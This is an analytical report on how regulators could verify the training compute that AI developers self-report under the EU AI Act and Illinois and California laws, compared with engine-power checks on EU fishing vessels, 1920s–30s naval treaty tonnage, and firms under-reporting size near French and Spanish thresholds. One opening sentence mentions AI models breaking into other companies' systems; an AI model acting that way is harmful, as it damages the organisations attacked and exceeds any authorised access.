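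Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The safety requests concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The others went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mondaq does not mention compute in either group. These priorities are understandable after a summer in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, but the Commission probably did not use the requests to check compute figures.

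The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, because it does not want to rely only on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests would examine what a model does, and the Commission might use the results to estimate compute from performance, though that method is uncertain.

An investigation can start without a declaration from the developer. The AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a model if at least a simple majority of the panel agrees, according to its rules on EUR-Lex. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. It is therefore a plausible place to raise suspicions about a model whose performance does not fit its declared compute.

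Staff numbers limit how many such suspicions the AI Office can pursue. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Fortune, the Office has since been adding 38 people to monitor companies. The same staff also have to assess safety frameworks and follow up incidents, so checks that take weeks of work on one company's cluster records will probably remain rare.

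### Audits in Illinois and California

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The report must explain any deviations.

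The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its earlier, engrossed text, does not specifically require an audit to check training compute. It also does not list compute among the required contents of a transparency report. An auditor could reasonably check whether the developer has left out a model the law covers, so whether the audit tests the figure will depend on how the auditor understands the task. A careful auditor would ask for a list of all large training runs, including those the developer considers exempt, and compare it with the accounting records for computing costs.

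Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after, according to DLA Piper (2026). The report could help an investigator who became suspicious later, provided that the auditor had recorded the compute. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

California has chosen a voluntary system. SB 813, signed in September 2026, instructs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to undergo an audit. A developer may still want one, because a court may take into account that the audit took place if the developer is sued over harm caused by its model. This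 gives developers a reason to have a model's risks assessed, but no particular reason to have someone check a claim that they are below the compute threshold. A separate bill, AB 1405, provides for a state registry of AI auditors, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none had established an independent technical way to verify them. No measure since then provides one. The EU now has legal powers that it could use to check a figure, and Illinois will have auditors who could do so if they chose, but both would work mainly from records the developer supplies. Of the methods Ansari considers deployable today, the cloud companies' data comes closest to an independent measurement, but neither the EU's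 information power nor the Illinois audit gives a regulator direct access to it. Chips that count their own operations would provide a more direct measurement, but they are still at the research stage.

### What outsiders can learn

Developers publish little that outsiders could use to check their figures. Among the developers of the reasoning models that Erben and colleagues considered in their 2025 study, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees. They cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example of good technical documentation, but even that paper does not fully describe the training data or give a timeline for the run.

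The laws do not fill this gap. In Europe, the summary that providers must publish covers only training content, and the American state laws require no compute figure.

A regulator could look for bunching, an unusual concentration of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but published estimates are too imprecise for this. Even with one of Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could be listed at anywhere from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25, so a real cluster just below the 10^25 threshold would be spread across both sides of it. Where Epoch AI bases its estimate on a developer's own figures, any falsehood in those figures will also carry over into the estimate.

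The Commission could get more exact figures for the test by requesting them from every provider near the threshold, but it would still have few models to work with. Suppose 40 models fall between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About two of them should lie between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and there would be only about a 4% chance of finding five or more there. But a developer may have stopped training early to stay below the threshold, which is lawful, or chosen a favourable method of counting. The Commission could therefore use bunching to decide which records to request first, but it would need the records themselves to establish whether anyone had misreported.

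An absence of proven cases would be weak evidence of honesty at this stage. If five developers had under-reported and each had a 10% chance of exposure, there would be a 59% chance that none had been exposed. With 50 such developers, that chance would be about 0.5%, so a long period without proven cases could eventually be evidence against widespread misreporting, provided that someone was checking the figures. The Commission's enforcement powers are only two months old, and its first requests concentrated on safety and copyright. The Commission also turns first to technical discussions, so a developer could correct a false figure without creating a public case.

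## Engine power and warship tonnage declared by the regulated party

Training compute thresholds are too recent to have produced a proven case of misreporting. The European Union's limits on fishing vessels' engine power and the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 have a longer record. Under both, the regulated party declared a physical quantity, engine power or warship tonnage, and someone else later measured it.

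### Why the EU caps engine power

The EU sets catch quotas for most commercial fish stocks and also limits the capacity of its fishing fleet. A more powerful engine can pull a larger net and pull it faster, so engine power is an input proxy for how much a vessel can catch. Each member state's fleet has one ceiling on total engine power and another on gross tonnage, a measure of the vessels' enclosed volume. A new vessel may join the fleet only after an equal amount of capacity leaves it (European Court of Auditors, *EU fisheries controls*, 2017).

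Some fisheries also limit fishing effort, which is capacity multiplied by days at sea. A vessel with a certified power of 400 kilowatts that fishes for 100 days is recorded as using 40,000 kilowatt-days. If its engine delivers 600 kilowatts, the true figure is 60,000. Under such a limit, the owner benefits from every kilowatt hidden, whereas an AI developer only needs its reported compute to fall below the threshold.

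According to the European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025), a national authority, or a private ship-inspection company acting for it, certifies the maximum power an engine can produce continuously. Either may certify a figure only if the engine cannot exceed it. *Control of Fisheries*, the United Kingdom's retained version of the EU rules, requires owners to get a new certificate when they replace the engine or change main parts such as the turbocharger.

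Derated engines are the hardest to certify. Derating an engine means limiting its output, for example by reducing its maximum speed or the fuel it can inject. The engine could still produce more if somebody removed the limit. Authorities can seal mechanical settings, but on newer engines the limit is in software. According to the Commission's guidance, the tools for reading that software are scarce, and so are independent people who can use them.

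After certification, national authorities draw a sample of vessels according to risk and compare their documents, including position data, logbooks and the report of the sea trial. They have to measure the engine only if the documents look wrong or they have another reason for suspicion. Inspectors then attach strain gauges to the propeller shaft to measure torque (the twisting force) and use a second sensor to measure how fast the shaft turns:

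P = 2π × n × T

P is power in kilowatts, n is the number of turns per second and T is torque in kilonewton-metres. A shaft that turns four times a second with a torque of 20 kilonewton-metres carries about 503 kilowatts. The certificate gives the power at the engine, before losses in the gearbox. If the gearbox loses 4%, the engine produces about 524 kilowatts.

This measurement shows the engine's maximum power only if the engine is running at maximum power. On many vessels the master can change the pitch of the propeller blades, and a low pitch puts less load on the engine. Inspectors therefore have to watch the engine's settings as well as the gauges.

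### What inspectors found on board

The European Court of Auditors reviewed national checks in Scotland and Spain, which produced very different results. *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power* (Siggins, 2019) describes a larger study that the European Commission ordered from a contractor, Roos Diesel Analysis. Oceana's *Engines Under Control* (2025) examined trawlers and purse seiners (vessels that surround a shoal with a net) in the Spanish Mediterranean.

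| Check | Basis | Vessels | Power above the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2013 and 2015 | Measurement | 24 | 1 vessel (4%) |
| Spain, 2015 | Measurement | 15 | 7 vessels (47%) |
| Commission's study, 2019 | Measurement | 68, in 14 countries | 51% of checks |
| Oceana, 2025 | Documents, interviews and technical studies | 50 | Apparently 94% |

None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for the whole European fleet, which had about 84,000 vessels at the end of 2015. The Spanish authorities checked the papers of 97 vessels chosen at random and then measured 15 of them. The seven offenders were 47% of the vessels measured and 7% of the sample, so the true share among the 97 was at least 7%. It was higher if any of the 82 unmeasured vessels had false papers that looked correct. The auditors warned against extrapolating the Spanish result to the rest of the fleet.

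The Commission's consultants grouped their inspections by type of fishing, such as beam trawling in the North Sea, bottom trawling in the Mediterranean and deep-sea longlining off the Azores. The Commission had also asked them to follow up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish vessel. Including these vessels probably raised the share of offenders in the sample. A random sample of 68 vessels would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't apply here because the vessels weren't chosen at random.

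Other circumstances probably lowered the share. The inspections were meant to be unannounced, but the consultants suspected that local authorities in Ireland had warned owners. Ireland's Sea Fisheries Protection Authority maintained that the visits had been unannounced. On one Irish vessel, the seal on the fuel control did not match the derated output. On another, the consultants found signs of tampering with the engine settings before the check, and the master refused to go above 72% of full propeller pitch.

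In such cases the consultants recorded indirect signs of non-compliance, finding them on 16% of the vessels and no signs on 35%. These figures and the 51% add up to 102%, so the categories probably overlap slightly or use different totals. Some owners of the vessels with no signs may have turned the engine down in time.

The 51% figure also counts a vessel slightly over its certified power the same as one at twice that power. Siggins mentions several Spanish cases of "substantial magnitude" without giving figures. Oceana found engines with two, three or even eight times their declared power, and judged that a fifth of the vessels exceeded the legal maximum of 904 horsepower for trawlers or 455 for purse seiners. These figures are weaker evidence than the Commission's because Oceana campaigns for stricter fishing rules and inferred them without measuring power at the shaft, but they fit the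 earlier findings in Spain. Oceana blames engine makers, installers, certifiers and officials as well as fishers, so in its account, having an outsider sign the certificate did little to prevent fraud.

The legal basis for inspections was weak. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland doubted that their fisheries inspectors were allowed to measure engines, and member states could not force owners to cooperate. One French vessel evaded its check, and the consultants were unable to inspect any vessels in Greece. In *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*, Changeur reported that the consultants considered the national systems ineffective and said some countries had none.

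### Errors in the registers

Wrong figures in a register can be honest mistakes. In 60% of the Scottish cases that the European Court of Auditors tested, the vessel's capacity in the fleet register differed from the figure in its registration documents. In most of these cases the register showed more capacity, by 30% on average. Owners have little reason to overstate a capped quantity, so these were probably clerical errors. In France, engine power differed in 26% of the cases tested, but the auditors did not report in which direction.

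The Commission concluded in 2016 that every coastal member state was within its ceiling for engine power. It had added up the registered figures, so the conclusion depended on the accuracy of the certificates. Six countries were at almost 95% of their ceilings. A fleet at 95% exceeds its ceiling if its true power is 6% above the registered total. Of those six countries, only Croatia and Bulgaria had adopted a plan for checking engines by the end of 2015.

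When the Spanish and Scottish authorities found excess power, they required the owners to correct it and stopped some vessels from fishing until the owners did. An owner can correct the excess by derating the engine again under new seals, replacing it, or declaring the higher power. Declaring the higher power is not always possible, because some fisheries ban engines above a certain size and a higher declaration uses more of the national ceiling.

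### Continuous measurement from 2028

The consultants recommended seals on engine settings or devices that measure power continuously. The Commission raised the findings with the member states and opened 15 "pre-infringement" dialogues, which come before formal legal action against a government. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), many governments have since increased their efforts to certify and check engines.

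The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (2023) revised the fisheries control rules and added Article 39a, which requires vessels at high risk of breaking the limits to carry a device that continuously measures and records engine power. The regulation is in force, but this requirement applies only from 10 January 2028. That is sixteen years after national authorities had to start checking engines by sample, and more than eight years after the study that exposed the weakness of those checks.

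The device measures torque at the shaft, as inspectors do, and stores the results on board. VAF's *New EU engine power monitoring requirements*, a page by a company that sells these devices, gives the required accuracy as 2.5%. The Commission's margin for training compute is 30%, twelve times as wide.

A vessel with an approved device will be exempt from the sample checks, although the authorities will still review the recorded data. An operator who wants to cheat then has a reason to tamper with the device rather than the engine. The revised rules cover this by making it an infringement to manipulate either one to exceed the certified power. Some existing vessels have no suitable place on the shaft for the gauges, and the European Commission has found no alternative method good enough for certification. The Commission suggests that authorities could reasonably demand structural changes to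 these vessels.

Gross tonnage has had less attention. None of the four administrations the auditors visited verified it, because the EU had never adopted detailed rules for doing so. Tonnage is also a poor proxy for fishing capacity in one respect, since larger crew quarters increase it without helping the vessel catch more fish. The Commission plans new indicators that would separate fishing capacity from space used for better working conditions or environmental equipment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Kadis outlines EU fisheries reforms, pledges tangible results by 2028* (2026).

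### Standard displacement and what it left out

The naval treaties also had to settle which parts of a ship to count. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their warships to stop a building race. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers, which were smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons. It also capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. Treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 extended or revised these limits.

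A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so its displacement equals its weight. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war, with crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Britain and the United States had to operate across oceans, so a limit that counted fuel would have left them less weight for guns and armour than a navy that stayed near home.

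Two cruisers of 10,000 tons standard displacement could weigh 12,000 and 13,000 tons at sea, and both would comply. The European compute rules allow similar differences by leaving out failed experiments and the training of parent models. In both cases the declared figure is smaller than what an outside observer would measure.

Governments had to tell each other the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline) of each new battleship. The treaties did not provide for inspectors, so nobody had the right to board a foreign ship and check these figures.

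### One favourable count and three false declarations

The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* are the clearest case of favourable counting. The United States converted them from unfinished battlecruisers, and each came to about 36,000 tons, although the treaty limited such conversions to 33,000. Another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. The United States applied this clause to the two carriers and listed them at 33,000 tons, with a footnote stating that the figure left out the allowance. Other governments could dispute whether the clause covered conversions, but the footnote showed them how the United States had reached its figure.

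The other three ships in the table had no such explanation. The figures for actual tonnage are approximate, because historians' estimates differ.

| Ship | Declared standard tonnage | Actual standard tonnage | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* (United States) | 33,000, with the footnote | About 36,000 | 9% |
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | 10,000 | About 11,700 | 17% |
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% |
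| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | About 41,000 | 17% |

*Gorizia* was one of four Italian heavy cruisers that exceeded the limit. After an explosion of aircraft fuel damaged her in 1936, she went into dry dock at Gibraltar, a British naval base, where dockyard staff could see the whole hull. An engineer can use a hull's shape and draught to calculate the volume of water the ship displaces, and so its weight. An extra 1,700 tons would make a cruiser of her dimensions float roughly 60 centimetres deeper.

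An observer watching her at sea could not have reached the same conclusion, because 1,700 tons of fuel, which did not count toward the limit, would have had the same effect on her draught. The British concluded that she was well over 10,000 tons, but naval histories record no formal protest. The Washington Treaty was due to expire within months, and Britain probably saw little to gain from a dispute with Italy.

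Japan had a different reason to understate *Mogami*'s tonnage. The London treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of each of the three largest navies, so a lower figure for one ship left more room for others. If each of the four ships in the class was 2,500 tons over its declared weight, Japan gained 10,000 tons, which is more than the declared weight of a fifth ship. Part of the excess came after the first ships entered service, when Japan had to strengthen hulls that had proved too weak, but the design had already exceeded the declared figure by about 1,000 tons.

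The British were suspicious of *Mogami* because Japan claimed fifteen guns and very high speed on 8,500 tons. The British navy's chief designer reportedly remarked that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. A regulator who estimates training compute from a model's test scores likewise infers size from performance. Britain and the United States responded to *Mogami* by designing larger cruisers, which the treaty allowed.

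*Mogami* also resembled a derated engine, in that her designers had made it possible to replace her gun turrets with larger ones. The treaty classed her as a light cruiser because of her 6.1-inch guns, and Japan fitted 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed. The gun size Japan declared was accurate at the time, and any inspection then would have confirmed it.

Germany had not signed the Washington Treaty, but it accepted limits through agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937. It understated *Bismarck*'s tonnage, which it declared as 35,000 tons, and also her draught, so that the dimensions and the tonnage roughly agreed. Some British naval planners took the shallow draught as a sign that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic. Comparing two figures from the same source had misled them, and comparing two compute estimates from one developer carries the same risk. Britain learned the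 ship's true size only during the war, when the limit no longer mattered.

The treaty powers reacted more strongly to missing information than to these false figures. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and then refused to say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. In 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

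The fishing evidence shows that misreporting can become common where the authorities seldom measure, but its rates do not apply to AI developers. Fishers gain from extra power on every trip, and thousands of owners make the decision separately. Fishers also watch each other work, while AI developers rarely see a rival's training run. Changeur notes that the Commission had received many complaints about engines before it ordered the study.

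The warships may be a better guide to how much a developer would understate its training compute. *Gorizia* and *Bismarck* had to appear to comply with a limit on each ship, much as a developer has to appear to be below a threshold, and both exceeded their declared tonnage by about a sixth. The excess mattered militarily but was small enough to go unnoticed for years. Understating training compute by the same proportion would fall well within the Commission's 30% margin.

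The penalties also differ. A country that discovered a false declaration could protest, build more ships or leave the treaty, but each response would hurt its own finances or diplomatic relations. The European Commission can fine a provider without comparable harm to itself.

The largest difference is that a ship or an engine can still be measured years after it is built, whereas a finished training run leaves mainly records. British engineers could examine *Gorizia* almost five years after Italy completed the ship, and a fisheries inspector can test a decades-old engine. After a training run, the chips move on to other work, and the model's weights do not show how much data the developer used.

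Training compute is easier to check than engine power in one respect, because the total for a finished run never changes. An engine's power can change after an inspection, so one accurate measurement does not show what it was last month or will be next week. A reliable record made during a training run would settle the total permanently. Securing the records early is therefore more important, since a developer that has lost or altered them cannot be asked to repeat the run.

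Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, a regulator could afford to repeat the training in a single serious case. It could also repeat only a short stretch, measure the operations in each step and multiply by the total number of steps. Either way, it would depend on the developer's records to know how much data the developer used and how long it trained.

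## Firms that report just under employee and revenue thresholds

When a rule covers thousands of firms, economists can look for gaming without visiting any of them, whereas fisheries inspectors and dockyard engineers had to examine each engine or ship. Firms that avoid a threshold leave too many reported values just below it and too few just above. This bunching appears in France at 50 employees, where several labour laws begin to apply, and in Spain at €6 million of revenue, where tax inspection becomes stricter.

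### How economists measure bunching

The method compares the sizes that firms report with the sizes they would report if the threshold did not exist. Nobody can observe the second set, so economists estimate it. They fit a smooth curve to the firms well away from the threshold, extend it across the gap, and count how far the number of firms just below the threshold exceeds the curve. In this invented example, a rule applies from 50 employees:

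| Employees reported | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 208 | 208 | 0 |
| 48 | 204 | 240 | +36 |
| 49 | 200 | 320 | +120 |
| 50 | 196 | 126 | −70 |
| 51 | 192 | 142 | −50 |
| 52 | 188 | 162 | −26 |
| 53 | 184 | 174 | −10 |
| 54 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

The excess at 48 and 49 employees is 156 firms, the same as the number missing between 50 and 53. The curve predicts 760 firms between 50 and 53, so about a fifth of them have moved below the threshold. This estimate depends on the curve, and if 230 firms would have reported 49 employees anyway, the excess is only 126.

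The table cannot show how the 156 firms came to report a lower number, because at least three methods produce the same excess of firms just under the threshold. A firm that needed 52 workers may have hired them all and written 49 on the form, which is misreporting. It may have stopped hiring at 49 and paid overtime instead, which is real adjustment, or kept 49 employees and moved the other three into a second company.

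A second measure of the same firms, one they find harder to falsify, can separate the first explanation from the others. If the firms really stopped at 49 employees, the second measure will show the same bunching, but if they lied, the bunching will disappear and the missing firms will appear at 50, 51 and 52. Economists have run this test on the French firms, and the result changed the interpretation of a well-known study.

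### The French rules at 50 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these rules cost the economy. It uses tax returns from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and bases its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. The returns show a sharp peak in the number of firms with 49 employees.

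In Garicano and colleagues' model, abler managers run larger firms, and the rules act like a tax on labour that starts at the 50th employee. Some managers stop at 49 to avoid the tax. Those who go further pay it and hire fewer people than they otherwise would. Garicano and colleagues assumed that without the rules, firm sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. They estimated β at about 1.8, which implies about 29% as many firms with 100 employees as with 50. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line.

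The French line breaks at the 50-employee threshold, with a bulge just below it and a dip from 50 to about 58 employees. After the dip, the line continues at the same slope but lower down. The cost estimate depends more on this lower line than on the bulge, although the bulge is more visible. Above the dip, there are an estimated 9% fewer firms of each size than the original line predicts. Firms in the model react strongly to labour costs, so an extra labour cost of 2.3% is enough to produce this drop.

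From this, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment. The figure falls to 1.3% if wages can drop freely to offset the rules.

They also found that about 12% of firms stayed at 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. The firms at 49 may have been reluctant to grow, but the data would look the same if they had kept hiring and still reported 49 each year.

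Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They argued that employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison, and that workers are harder to hide than income because they have contracts and pension rights. France also employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, which is what one would expect if they had really stopped hiring.

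The evidence on investment is weaker than it seems, because the number of workers comes from the same tax returns. A firm with 53 employees that declares 49 will appear to invest 8% more per worker, even if its investment and workforce haven't changed.

### A second count of the same workers

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the declared headcounts against social security records from 2002 to 2015, which list every job in every firm with its start date, end date and hours. They used the records to recalculate the figure required on the tax form, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. The peak at 49 employees disappears in the recalculated figures.

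Employers also supply the social security records, so these are not fully independent evidence. But they are much harder to falsify than a single total on a tax form, because certified payroll software produces them and each worker's pension depends on them. A policy brief by the same group, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), adds that errors expose a firm to heavy fines, including a fixed amount for each wrong or missing line.

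Employee counts on the tax form are inaccurate even where firms have no reason to lie. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the reconstructed employee count, though about half were within one employee of it. Around 50% of firms well below the 50-employee threshold declared too few employees, compared with about 70% of firms near it. This increase, rather than the 70% itself, suggests deliberate under-reporting.

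The size of the errors strengthens the case. Firms with 50, 51 and 52 employees are unusually likely to underreport by exactly one, two and three employees respectively, so that each declares 49. The pattern weakens further from the threshold but is still visible more than 20 employees above it. A firm with 70 employees that declares 49 understates its size by 30%.

Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether the tax returns were right and their own figures wrong. Random errors in the rebuilt headcounts could flatten a real peak at 49 by moving some of those firms to 50 and about as many to 48. Firms moved to 50 would appear to have declared one employee too few, and firms moved to 48 one too many. The data show a jump in the first group but not the second, so random error cannot explain the missing peak.

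### Why a false headcount worked

The threat of fines and prison did not apply to the headcount on the tax return. That headcount generally has no effect on the tax a firm owes, so tax inspectors had little reason to check it. Labour inspectors concentrated on workers whom employers had not declared at all. Askenazy and colleagues searched thousands of pages of the labour inspectorate's reports and found no sign that it verified firm sizes. From 2010, some firms had to declare another headcount that did affect a local tax, but the fine for understating it was only €200 per missing worker.

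What firms gained is less obvious, because the headcount on the tax return does not decide whether a firm needs a works council. The labour code instead uses full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one. Employers did not have to declare that figure to anyone, and neither employees nor outside unions had the data to calculate it. But the headcount from the tax return also appeared in the accounts that firms filed with the commercial courts, and websites published the resulting size class. A union looking for firms that should have a works council would probably start with those published size classes.

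Compliance with the works council requirement tracked the published employee count. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% at 50 declared employees, but did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents, the threshold in the labour code. Even among firms with about 70 full-time equivalents, more than half had not reported an election.

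Most firms that under-reported seem to have done so to postpone the duties rather than avoid them permanently. Askenazy and colleagues followed firms whose rebuilt headcount was between 50 and 54, and compared those that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not. The under-reporters had been growing faster and were more often reaching the threshold for the first time. Ten years later, they were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more.

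A case that France's highest civil court decided in 2017 shows how hard enforcement can be even after somebody has complained. A firm had no profit-sharing scheme in 2005 and argued that it had been too small to need one. Its works council, which it set up later, appointed an auditor, and the employer appointed another:

| Month | Works council's auditor | Employer's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | 50.31 employees | 49.98 employees |
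| January 2005 | 50.00 | 49.67 |
| March 2005 | 50.14 | 49.33 |

The court accepted the figures in the first column, and those three months decided the case. The two counts always differed by less than one employee, and both auditors could have been honest. A developer whose compute total is within a few percent of the legal threshold could face the same kind of dispute over what to count.

### How far the second study revises the first

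Askenazy and colleagues show that, contrary to the usual explanation, most of the peak at 49 employees comes from what firms wrote on the form. By the rebuilt count, firms that declared 49 employees grew no less than those that declared 50 or more. Some firms may still adjust their actual size, since the rebuilt headcounts vary slightly less from year to year just below the threshold than just above it.

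The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is harder to judge. It assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules and bear their cost, but many had no works council. However, when Garicano and colleagues repeated their calculation with social security data, they found a weaker peak but nearly the same drop in the number of larger firms. Most of their estimate comes from that drop, so the disappearance of the peak does not refute the estimate.

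The two groups disagree about what the social security data show. Askenazy and colleagues see a smooth distribution between 30 and 70 employees. They object to the official full-time-equivalent figures, one of the two social security measures that Garicano and colleagues tried, because those figures leave out many short or low-paid jobs. Garicano and colleagues fit a much wider range of firm sizes, so their result depends more on the assumption that French firms would follow a power law without the rules. Something other than the rules could also cause a drop across all larger firms.

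Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the cost may be smaller than earlier studies found, but they give no total of their own. Part of their evidence is that firms declaring 50 or more employees make about €1,100 less profit per employee each year, or €55,000 less for a firm of 50. They attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing, and argue that much of the money goes to workers instead of owners.

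One item in that calculation appears to be ten times too high. The calculation uses about €29,000 for the works council's budget, which is 0.2% of the payroll. For 50 employees who earn about €29,000 each, the budget would be €2,900. With that correction, the two rules explain about €30,000 of the €55,000 difference in profits, and almost half remains unexplained.

The interpretation of the peak also matters for policy. According to Askenazy and colleagues, supporters of a 2019 French law that softened the thresholds cited cost estimates like that of Garicano and colleagues. Relaxing a rule may help firms grow if they stay small to avoid it. But if they grow anyway and lie about their size, the government can instead check the reported figure against payroll records it already holds.

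### Spanish firms below €6 million of revenue

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that Spanish firms bunched just below €6 million in reported annual revenue, even though revenue might seem harder to misreport than a headcount that no one checks, because taxes depend on it and customers keep invoices. A Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million. *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that the unit devotes more resources to verifying those firms' transactions. Firms wanted to avoid this closer inspection and could do so by reporting slightly less revenue.

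A firm can report less revenue by hiding sales or by selling less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had no second record of each firm's sales to compare, whereas there was one for French workers, but they did have firms' reported spending on inputs. A 2020 description of their data lists revenue, input spending, employee numbers and payroll taxes, all from the accounts that Spanish firms must file with the Commercial Registry.

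Suppose a firm would normally sell €6.3 million of goods and spend €4.2 million on materials and wages, or 67% of its revenue. It wants to report €5.9 million:

| What the firm does | Reported revenue | Reported inputs | Inputs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | €6.3 million | €4.2 million | 67% |
| Produces less | €5.9 million | €3.9 million | 67% |
| Hides sales but reports its inputs truthfully | €5.9 million | €4.2 million | 71% |

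If many firms hide sales to stay below the threshold, the average ratio of inputs to reported sales should be unusually high just below it and fall above it. If firms produce less instead, the ratio should stay about the same. The test is less clear when firms also falsify their inputs. Paying some wages in cash to avoid payroll tax lowers the ratio because the firm reports too little labour, while inventing purchases to cut a tax bill raises it. Researchers therefore learn more from examining materials and labour separately than from their total.

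The Spanish evidence suggests that firms mainly change what they report and change their production less. Misreporting does less harm to the economy as a whole, because a firm that hides €400,000 of sales has still made the goods, while a firm that turns customers away produces less. The loss from hidden sales falls on the state and on honest taxpayers.

Bunching was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. An invoice exposes a false figure only if an official compares it with the seller's accounts, and the Large Taxpayers Unit had more staff time for such comparisons. A firm with traceable sales therefore had more to lose by crossing €6 million than a shop whose customers paid in cash. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe monitoring and traceable records as complements, meaning that each makes the other more effective.

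Firms can therefore misreport revenue to stay under a threshold, which matters for the AI laws that use a revenue threshold alongside a compute one. But the Spanish result is a poor guide to how often large AI developers would misstate their revenue. A firm with €6 million of sales may have one owner and a part-time bookkeeper, and hiding sales also reduces its taxes. A developer with hundreds of millions in revenue has outside auditors and usually wants to show investors a high figure.

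### Why the same tests would not work for AI developers

Both studies depend on data from many firms. In Spain, a single firm with an input share of 71% might just have had high costs that year, so the figure would not prove that it hid sales. Only the average over many firms just below €6 million, compared with the firms on either side, can suggest that some of them did.

The French increase in under-reporting, from about 50% of firms to 70%, would be just as hard to detect in a small group. Among 1,000 firms, an increase from 500 under-reporters to 700 could not plausibly be chance. Among ten AI models near a compute threshold, the same increase would be from five to seven, and a 50% rate would produce seven or more by chance about 17% of the time. To count the under-reporters, a regulator would also have to know each model's true compute.

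Comparing two records of the same quantity, by contrast, can work for a single firm, as it did in the French court case. For compute, the regulator would need a detailed record that, like the French payroll data, was made for another purpose and that the developer could not easily change. For developers that rent their chips, cloud companies' bills come closest.

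## What changes when someone else does the measuring

French officials already held the payroll records that could have exposed false headcounts, but nobody compared them with the tax returns. Other governments have taken a measurement away from the party with a reason to distort it, or confronted that party with someone else's figure. Economists have studied the results for personal income in Denmark, factory pollution in India, city air quality in China and company revenue in Ecuador.

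### Income that employers and banks report

Danish employers tell the tax authority what they paid each worker, and banks do the same for interest. The authority enters these amounts on the tax return before the taxpayer sees it. Other income, such as a decorator's earnings from private customers, appears on the return only if the taxpayer adds it.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a field experiment to compare evasion on the two kinds of income. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly selected half for a thorough audit. Tax offices normally audit returns that look suspicious, so ordinary audits reveal little about evasion among other taxpayers.

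The auditors found that taxpayers had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. Total evasion was low because third parties reported about 95% of all income. For example, someone who earns 380,000 kroner in wages and 20,000 from private customers, and hides 40% of the private earnings, hides 8,000 kroner, or 2% of their total income.

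The gap between the two rates suggests that evasion is low mostly because Danes are unable to cheat rather than unwilling to, since honest people would have declared their private earnings too. The next stage of the experiment supports this. A year later, the tax authority sent randomly selected taxpayers a letter threatening an audit. People who received it declared more self-reported income, but the letter had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly anything left to correct.

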